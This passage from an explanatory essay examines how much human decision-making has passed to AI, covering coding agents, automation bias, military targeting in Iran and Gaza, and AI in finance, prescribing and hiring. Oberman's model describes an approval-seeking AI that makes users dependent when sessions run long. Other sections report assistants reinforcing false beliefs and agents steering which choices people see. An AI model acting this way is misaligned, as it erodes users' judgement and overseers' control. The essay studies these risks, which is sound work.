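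That is a reasonable standard, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people meet it. About 32 percent of them supplied missing context or a correction. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had enough to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Someone also has to be present to interrupt. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and one of Nuro's agents ran from ten at night until five in the morning.

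The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. In 35 percent of these pauses, it offered a choice between approaches. These questions bring people back into decisions they might otherwise have missed, but they also give the agent some control over the agenda, because it picks which questions to ask and which options to offer. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

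The February study also covered nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of these actions, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic calls these figures reassuring and says agent adoption is in its early days.

Anthropic treats its estimate of human involvement as an upper bound because Claude classified the actions, and researchers who checked its work found that it had sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. Customers may also review work later, though, in ways that Anthropic cannot see. Humans were involved in 67 percent of actions on highly complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest. People can also be involved without paying attention, as the testers demonstrated. Irreversible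 actions are a small share of the total, but they add up over long tasks. If they were spread evenly, an agent would take one every 125 steps.

Nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, where people can test a result before they use it. The study covers one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became standard. Newer figures show heavier use and fewer step-by-step approvals. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, based on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. By June, almost half of users had written standing rules to let some commands through without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

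### Automation bias outside coding

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits long before coding agents existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid monitored the instruments less well than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

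Expertise only partly protects people from an AI's mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists could see each scan and had formal authority to disagree with the suggestion. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 45 percent.

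A reviewer who disagrees with the AI may still make the decision worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better. So as AI improves, human review will preserve people's control but reduce accuracy in more tasks, and employers will notice the lower accuracy more readily than the preserved control.

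Mitchell and colleagues argue that telling people to concentrate harder will not solve this. Someone using an agent must judge each step, remember the plan and foresee side effects while doing their own job, and the agent usually produces text faster than anyone can read it. Seeing the machine's answer first also biases the user's own answer towards it. Besides planting errors and having reviewers record their own view first, Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions into a single review and rotating people between tasks. They also argue that long use of AI weakens the skills needed for oversight, which could make it harder for people to take decisions back.

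They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often partway through a plan. The evidence from coding partly supports each side. Users have shifted their attention from commands to plans and finished code, which looks sensible. But Yu's reviewers paid less attention to finished code as they gained experience, which is the sort of adaptation that worries Mitchell and colleagues.

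They add that the damage may compound. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on user feedback, including whether users approve a proposal. If tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favor such proposals, and later reviewers will find those even easier to approve without scrutiny. This is a hypothesis, and they do not show that it has happened to a particular system.

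Most of this research concerns laboratories or software and provides less evidence about how officials and doctors behave over years in the job, or about officers who approve military targets under time pressure.

### When the proposal concerns someone's own life

A person who asks an AI system whether to leave their partner sees no permission prompt, because the AI can only talk and the person has to act. *Who's in Charge?* examined how often people in this position give up their own judgement, using 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant on Claude.ai from one week of December 2025.

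It distinguishes three kinds of distortion, using the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Their picture of *reality* is distorted if the AI leads them to believe the forest is degraded scrubland. Their *value judgement* is distorted if they care about the forest but drift into the AI's view that economic needs should come first. Their *action* is distorted if they have the AI write their public comment and it does not express what they think. Reliance alone does not count as distortion. A sailor who navigates by satellite and has forgotten how to use the stars has lost a skill, but can still go where they want.

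A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the study mostly measures the potential for distortion. Severe potential for distorted beliefs about reality appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, usually because the AI had agreed emphatically with something the user already suspected. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5 percent of those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software.

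The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations people appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in 0.018 percent they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI wrote, regretted it immediately, and told the AI "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret, and people who still hold a false belief don't know they have anything to report. Low rates can still mean many conversations. A service with 100 million a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality.

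Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions positively more often than average. Ratings fell below average when people had visibly acted against their values, presumably because they regretted it, but stayed above average when people had come to believe something false. A company that relied on ratings would therefore notice some of the bad advice but mistake the rest for good advice.

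Most of the increase the study found in rated conversations came after May 2025. People were discussing personal subjects more often by then, but this cannot fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those subjects. The rate was still below 10 percent at the end of 2025.

These results share similar weaknesses with Anthropic's other studies. The data come from one company's product, and Claude rated the conversations, though more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The researchers saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether someone who asked for a script had already thought about the matter for a month. The study gives no reason to think that anyone but the user was deciding in the great majority of conversations, but in a small minority the user decided little except to press "send".

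### How an adviser gains influence

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models mathematically how someone could go from asking for advice to following it automatically. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places and is free to ignore any instruction, but no longer does.

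The model calls the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice ε. On each occasion the person does what the AI recommends with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to a simple rule:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message encourages reliance, for example by flattering the user. The last term shrinks as ε approaches 1, because someone who already follows nearly all the advice can't become much more reliant. Oberman proves that if the AI can recommend anything the person could do, a higher ε never improves the result the person can guarantee regardless of what the AI says, and may worsen it.

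An AI that aims for approval may have a reason to raise ε, because people who rely on an adviser question its answers less and rate them more highly. In Oberman's numerical example, a message that builds dependence is slightly less useful than a plain answer and immediately lowers the AI's approval by 0.1 units. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds about 0.01 units in every later round. The AI values each round 5 percent less than the one before. If its memory is wiped after 15 rounds, the first such message adds about 0.097 units over the 14 rounds that follow, so the AI does best by giving a plain answer. With 16 rounds the gain is 0.102, and building dependence becomes worthwhile. If the relationship never ends and reliance never fades, the best strategy is to build dependence for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice nearly half the time, and then to give plain answers.

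The exact numbers apply only to this example, but the switch between 15 and 16 rounds shows that the same AI, with the same aims, can be harmless in short sessions and manipulative in a long relationship. A test of single answers before release could therefore miss the problem. Oberman considers two safeguards. A fixed cap on how much of a person's behaviour may follow the advice limits how much control they can lose from then on. Regular memory wipes can remove the AI's incentive to build dependence, if the wipes are frequent enough. Neither safeguard reverses what has already happened, such as a house sale the person agreed to on the AI's advice, and both make a good adviser less useful.

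How far this describes existing assistants depends on whether their training rewards dependence. The higher ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that it could. But the same study also tested a model of human preferences, of the kind companies use in training, on 360 invented conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. This is some evidence that training does not strongly reward dependence, though it also means this part of training would do little to prevent dependence.

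Oberman calls the rule for reliance a caricature, and it leaves out a lot. In the numerical example, plain answers build no reliance, but the driver stopped checking because the directions were good. The person's goals never change in the model, although a long relationship with an adviser might well change them. The person can also do only two things with advice, obey it or ignore it. A driver who receives an odd instruction might guess that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. Someone who uses advice this way is still deciding, however often they ask for it. Neither the model nor the conversation data shows how many people use advice this way.

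## Who chooses the targets in a war fought with AI?

Like users of coding agents, officers who approve military targets can receive proposals faster than they can study them. But nobody can undo a missile strike, while a developer can often repair the damage from a bad command.

The main recent case is Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence on a digital map and recommends targets. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every regional command in the US military already uses it.

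### From a sensor to a strike

Much of the process is secret, but American doctrine and press reports give an outline. The president and senior commanders first decide what a campaign should achieve. Planners then work out which kinds of target, such as missile launchers or naval bases, matter for that purpose.

Satellites, drones, intercepted messages and other sources then supply data. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by the US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, describes AI systems that combined hundreds of intelligence sources to generate recommendations. Analysts also draw on older records, including target data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Maven helps identify and rank possible targets. Officials told Klare that it also helped choose the weapons (*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

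Anthropic's model Claude remained in use inside Maven during a dispute between the company and the Pentagon, but accounts differ on what it did there. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a report that the military used Claude for "target identification". Both accounts could be true, since someone still has to decide whether to treat a point of interest as a target.

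Under US doctrine, people should choose targets in several stages. Analysts establish what a site is and what it does for the enemy, and other intelligence staff check their work. Lawyers and planners consider whether an attack would be lawful, how many civilians it might kill, and whether the site is on a list of protected places. A commander then approves the target and assigns forces, and a crew launches the weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* describes a 2016 Pentagon manual with 230 pages on developing targets alone.

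Someone at each stage can refuse, but they mostly rely on the record from the previous stage. If that record describes a school as a naval building, five approvals may amount to only one check.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, said that AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Some of these had little to do with choosing what to attack. Brennan reports that intelligence about threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach American aircrews and now takes two or three seconds. This presumably gave the crews more control, because they could avoid a missile they would otherwise have learned about too late.

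### How much time could each target get?

US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, says the first day's total was ten times what the military could process before Maven, and doubts that anyone could have examined the targets closely.

That depends on how many people reviewed the targets, which public reports do not include. The figures below are therefore an illustration. They assume that each reviewer spends an entire 12-hour shift reviewing targets and that only one person reviews each target.

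| Reviewers | Time per target on the first day (1,000 targets) | Time per target on an average day (340 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | About 2 minutes |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | About 70 hours |

The rows for 20 and 2,000 people are based on a real comparison. In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an American army corps using Maven in exercises had matched the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The remaining staff may have as much time for judgement as before if AI has taken over only clerical work, but the military has lost some of its checks if the people no longer needed also used to notice mistakes.

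The table could understate the time available, because the military can study a fixed site such as a naval base for months before a war, and a single review may cover several targets there. The table could also overstate the time, because staff must also review the proposals they reject, and one senior officer may have to give the final approval for many targets.

Target information prepared in advance also goes out of date. Suppose it takes half an hour to compare a target with a recent satellite image. Checking all 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 analysts. A military fighting on this scale could probably find 42 analysts, provided it had recent images for them to study. Careful checks are therefore possible even at a high rate of strikes, but commanders must choose to commit the staff and time.

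### Gospel and Lavender

Well before the Iran campaign, Israel used AI to recommend targets in Gaza, including its Gospel system, which recommends buildings and other sites. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that it used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine had produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. Israel attacked about half of those, so something other than the machine's output still determined which ones.

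Another system, Lavender, rated people. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

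At 20 seconds per name, five people could check all 37,000 in about a week. But the check could only catch women whom Lavender had marked by accident, so it would miss a male civilian whose phone records resembled a militant's. The officers had formal authority to reject any name, but they had almost no information on which to base a rejection.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, Lavender displaced the analysts who used to decide which individuals were militants, but commanders still decided to rely on its list and set the limit on how many civilians a strike on a junior militant could kill.

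### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran campaign, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

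The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Livingstone (2026) explains in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the attack. Within two weeks, reporters learned that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible. A person familiar with that finding said CENTCOM had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*.

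The inquiry was still unpublished in late October, and the public had no official explanation. Investigators had sent their findings to CENTCOM in April, and an official quoted by KEYT, an American television station, attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, yet had not formally released any findings.

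### Old data, ignored warnings and reliance on AI

Press reports describe three failures, and AI has a different part in each.

The record of the site was about ten years out of date. This kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Intelligence officers had picked the wrong building, and checking their databases didn't reveal the mistake because the embassy was still listed at its old address.

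A change in human priorities may have made matters worse in Minab. The New York Times reports that Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority, whereas the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea. The campaign would therefore have drawn heavily on a part of the database that analysts had little reason to keep current.

People also appear to have ignored warnings. Three sources told CNN that the platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people repeatedly disregarded them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, people went ahead despite a correct warning from the software, which is not the usual kind of automation bias. If only a few other targets carried the same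 alert, somebody knowingly took a particular risk, but if hundreds did, staff may have dismissed the alerts out of habit, much as users of coding agents approve one command after another.

The evidence that the military relied too much on AI comes mainly from a Bloomberg investigation in September. Officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. The newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) repeats these findings, but its headline overstates them by blaming only AI.

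Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. This could mean that the software itself identified the building, or that it gave a high rank to an entry analysts had made years earlier. The outdated coordinates seem to fit the second explanation better but do not prove it. In either case, Maven helped bring the site to the attention of whoever approved the strike.

Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He said a targeter should treat the first images of a site as only the start of the work. This criticism applies whether the images come from a colleague or a machine.

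The retired general David Petraeus said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but it matters more what that person saw, how long they looked, and whether they could have held the target back for another day without getting into trouble. Public reports do not establish any of this.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve every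 strike.

The rule also exempts systems that are not weapons. Maven recommends targets but does not fire weapons. On a plain reading, the rule covers a missile that selects its own target, but not software that an officer uses to choose a target for an ordinary one. According to CNN, general law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

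The directive may soon change, or may already have changed. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. In June, Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) warned against any revision that shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to use their own judgement. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for clearer definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text. If it has not, the 2023 wording still applies.

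A Senate committee has approved more specific rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says they would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop a system, and records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Such records could answer several open questions about Minab, but only if the rules covered software like Maven as well as weapons.

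### Is approval at this speed a form of control?

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from organisations including Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that when people and machines work at very different speeds, the technology may drive human decisions instead of supporting them.

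Defenders of the system reply that AI speeds up the preparation and people still decide. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran, although AI changed how it worked. A commander who gets a well-organised file in seconds may have more time to think than one who waits two days for a poor file. Brennan sees large military advantages in these systems but argues that analysts must know when to question what the systems recommend.

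The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. People chose to go to war, made Iran's navy a priority and set the pace of the strikes. The cognitive scientist Marcus argues in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations* that AI had little to do with the strategy. Marcus can easily imagine that chatbots flattered senior officials about their plans, but this is speculation. On the available evidence, AI did not displace anyone from these larger decisions.

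The critics' case is stronger for individual targets. Maven influenced which sites officers saw and in what order, which gave it a good deal of control over the agenda. No public figures show how many of its suggestions officers rejected or how long they took to decide, so we don't know whether they did more than accept them. The military could test this by running an exercise at the pace of the Iran campaign, planting former bases that are now schools or clinics in a simulated target list, and counting how many of them its staff reject.

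The commanders could also have gone more slowly. A naval base doesn't move, and it's hard to see what the United States would have lost by spending another day checking the buildings around this one. People still decided the pace, which suggests that AI is at an early stage. But faster tools may change what people ask for. Noah Sylvia, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), said the quicker tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. Against an enemy that could strike back at the same speed, they might feel they had no choice but to move fast.

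CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An AI system that compares every target with recent images might well detect a new wall and a playground that a hurried analyst would miss, but if it checks targets against the same old database, it will confirm the mistake.

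## How many decisions have governments, companies and markets handed over?

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the strongest general case that AI is at an early stage. It argues that what AI can do is a poor guide to how soon institutions will rely on it. The paper excludes military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics.

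They separate inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products with it and from a person's or firm's decision to adopt one. *Diffusion*, the spread of use through society as firms, habits and laws change to fit, is slower still. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work.

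Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier catalogued about 50 ways organisations make decisions about individuals using predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical formulas that are decades old. More complex systems can fail in ways their developers miss. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that a doctor had already recognised.

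The catalogue is good evidence that modern AI spreads slowly in such fields. It is weaker evidence that people still make the decisions, because a judge who always follows a simple formula has given up as much judgement as one who always follows a language model.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which machines make a great many decisions and people stay in control by setting the tasks and the limits. They don't predict that people will go on making most decisions. They argue that if a person has to approve every action, usually either the person approves actions without really checking them or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic stops, and they expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising AI. They think companies will want this control because poorly controlled AI makes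 too many mistakes to be good business.

### Has AI spread as slowly as they expected?

The essay cites a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Newer figures also show that use is widespread, but that most American employees still work without AI on most days. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that in the third quarter of 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 percent used it daily.

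Software companies have moved much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI appeared to have a modest effect on real software engineering, but it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Banks and insurers have also been quick to try AI agents. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. "Autonomy" could cover anything from sorting emails to moving money.

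The thesis does not depend on AI improving slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that readers who adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, the great advances in AI's abilities during 2026 do not refute it. The essay *AI is not normal technology* makes the better objection that a gradual start does not show that AI will go on behaving like electricity. The figures so far can't settle that. At least in ordinary offices, they fit an early stage better than a completed takeover, but they measure how many people use AI, not what it decides.

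### What British banks and insurers let AI decide

The Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, have asked firms directly how much their AI systems decide on their own. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75 percent of firms in their third survey used AI, up from 58 percent in 2022. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 55 percent of all reported uses involved some automated decision-making, and 24 percent of those were semi-autonomous, meaning that the system made a range of decisions but left critical or ambiguous ones to a person. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* adds that one use in 50 was fully autonomous.

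These percentages are easier to compare as shares of 100 uses.

| How much the AI decides | Uses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing automatically | 45 |
| Something, but less than a semi-autonomous system | About 40 |
| A range of matters, with a person for critical or ambiguous ones | About 13 |
| Everything within its task | 2 |

The table includes the fully autonomous uses in the 55. The Stack counts them separately ("a further 55%"), which would move only two uses from the first row to the second. Most uses also had a small impact, for instance because they affected few customers.

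The survey is weaker evidence of an early stage in 2024 than it first appears, because it counts uses, and a single use can make millions of decisions. Suppose a bank has 50 AI systems, and 49 summarise documents while one blocks suspicious card payments without human approval. Only 2 percent of the bank's uses are fully autonomous, but that one system makes nearly all the decisions AI makes there. Firms also classified their own systems, so a lender whose officers never override a credit score could report in good faith that people make its decisions.

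Firms had also become more dependent on outside suppliers. Other companies supplied the systems for a third of all uses, up from 17 percent in 2022, and the three largest suppliers accounted for 44 percent of the models that firms reported. A bank's board may find it harder to change a system that another company built.

These 2024 figures still seem to be the latest. *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (Crowdfund Insider, April 2026) reported that a fourth survey was due that year, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relies on the 2024 results while describing further survey work as under way. The published figures therefore predate the agents that financial firms have since deployed. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, summarises a more recent global survey, which concluded that "traditional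 manual oversight" no longer suits the technology and that errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated.

### Prescriptions in Utah

Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to slow AI down in fields like medicine, but Utah has set some of its rules aside. Its officials can suspend a state rule for one company, for a limited time, to learn whether the rule should change. On 6 January 2026, in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce announced the first American trial of "autonomous AI" for renewing prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

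The company, Doctronic, may renew a doctor's prescription for any of 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, gathers medical information, and either recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

In the first phase, a doctor reviews each recommended renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the AI may send renewals directly to the pharmacist, and doctors check cases afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that pharmacists can still refer any renewal to a doctor, and that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name. In the third phase, doctors review only random samples.

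Press coverage described the pilot as further along than it was. Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, wrote in July that the state had let an AI renew prescriptions "without a doctor". But seven months after the announcement, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic was still in the first phase, with doctors approving every renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle described the arrangement as "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work".

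Results from the first five months suggest that these doctors did not simply approve whatever the AI recommended. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The first reviewing doctor agreed with about 66 of these and wanted more information on the other six. The AI did not recommend renewing the remaining 28, and the doctor thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them. The doctor therefore disagreed with the AI in roughly 15 cases out of 100. A higher figure, 97 percent agreement on renewals, counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. Officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

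Doctors' agreement with the AI is a risky basis for reducing their supervision of it. Utah's pilots generally have to reach a set rate of agreement before moving to lighter supervision, but a tired doctor who approved everything would raise that rate and make checking seem unnecessary. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the first results, though the state has begun an independent review. Planting a few unsafe renewals among the real ones would show whether doctors catch them.

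Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug. The state now requires 250 for each group of medications. Even that leaves some doubt, because a system that made a serious mistake in 1.2 percent of renewals would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 250 without making one.

The state changed the terms partly under pressure. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that doctors were reviewing every renewal, and did not suspend the pilot. Officials have since set up a working group with the board and removed two drugs from the list. They can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Doctronic's first term ran only to October 2026, and any extension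 requires a new decision. By the tests of an early stage, the state clearly still controls this programme, although the doctors' board had less influence over its start than one might expect.

Utah has since gone further with a trial in which the company Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne creams to adults who have not seen a doctor about them (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Doctors must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will issue prescriptions itself and a doctor will review them afterwards, daily according to ASCO AI in Oncology and weekly according to the state office. The system can choose only among preapproved treatments, and cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, counts three new trials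 that could eventually run without human review. There are about 40 more proposals, according to the state's slides.

If Nolla reaches its second stage, the AI will make decisions that the doctor learns about only afterwards. It would then have displaced human decision-making in a consequential field, though under rules that people wrote and can withdraw. An unnecessary acne cream does little damage before the next review, but the same delay would be much more worrying for a drug that can kill within a day.

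### Filtering job applicants

Hiring is a harder case because a recruiter who relies on a ranking may never open most applications, whereas Utah's doctors see each case the AI recommends.

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that many large American employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it and received only rejections. He sent one application around one in the morning and was rejected less than an hour later. He alleges that the screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers control their own hiring. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed against Workday as the employers' agent, because the complaint described software that took part in the decision rather than just applying the employer's criteria. In 2025 the judge allowed other older applicants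 to join the age claim. Neither ruling determined whether the allegations were true.

Workday told the court that 1.1 billion rejections had passed through its tools in the period the case covered. This is probably the closest anyone has come to counting such decisions, but it doesn't show how many the software made, because employers also use the system to record their own rejections.

Recruiters who review candidates themselves can still follow AI recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with and without AI recommendations. Without AI, or with recommendations that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group up to 90 percent of the time. The decisions were simulated, and a manager who will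 have to work with the new employee may be more careful. But the experiment shows that giving a person the final choice does not ensure that the decision reflects their own preferences.

### A legal answer to who decides

The EU's highest court considered much the same question in a case about credit. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its general method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision.

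This mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, and a bank employee signed it, the article might apply to neither the lender nor the agency. The agency that calculated the score would then have no duty to explain it, and the lender would be unable to.

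On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the EU judges considered what determined the outcome rather than who formally made the decision.

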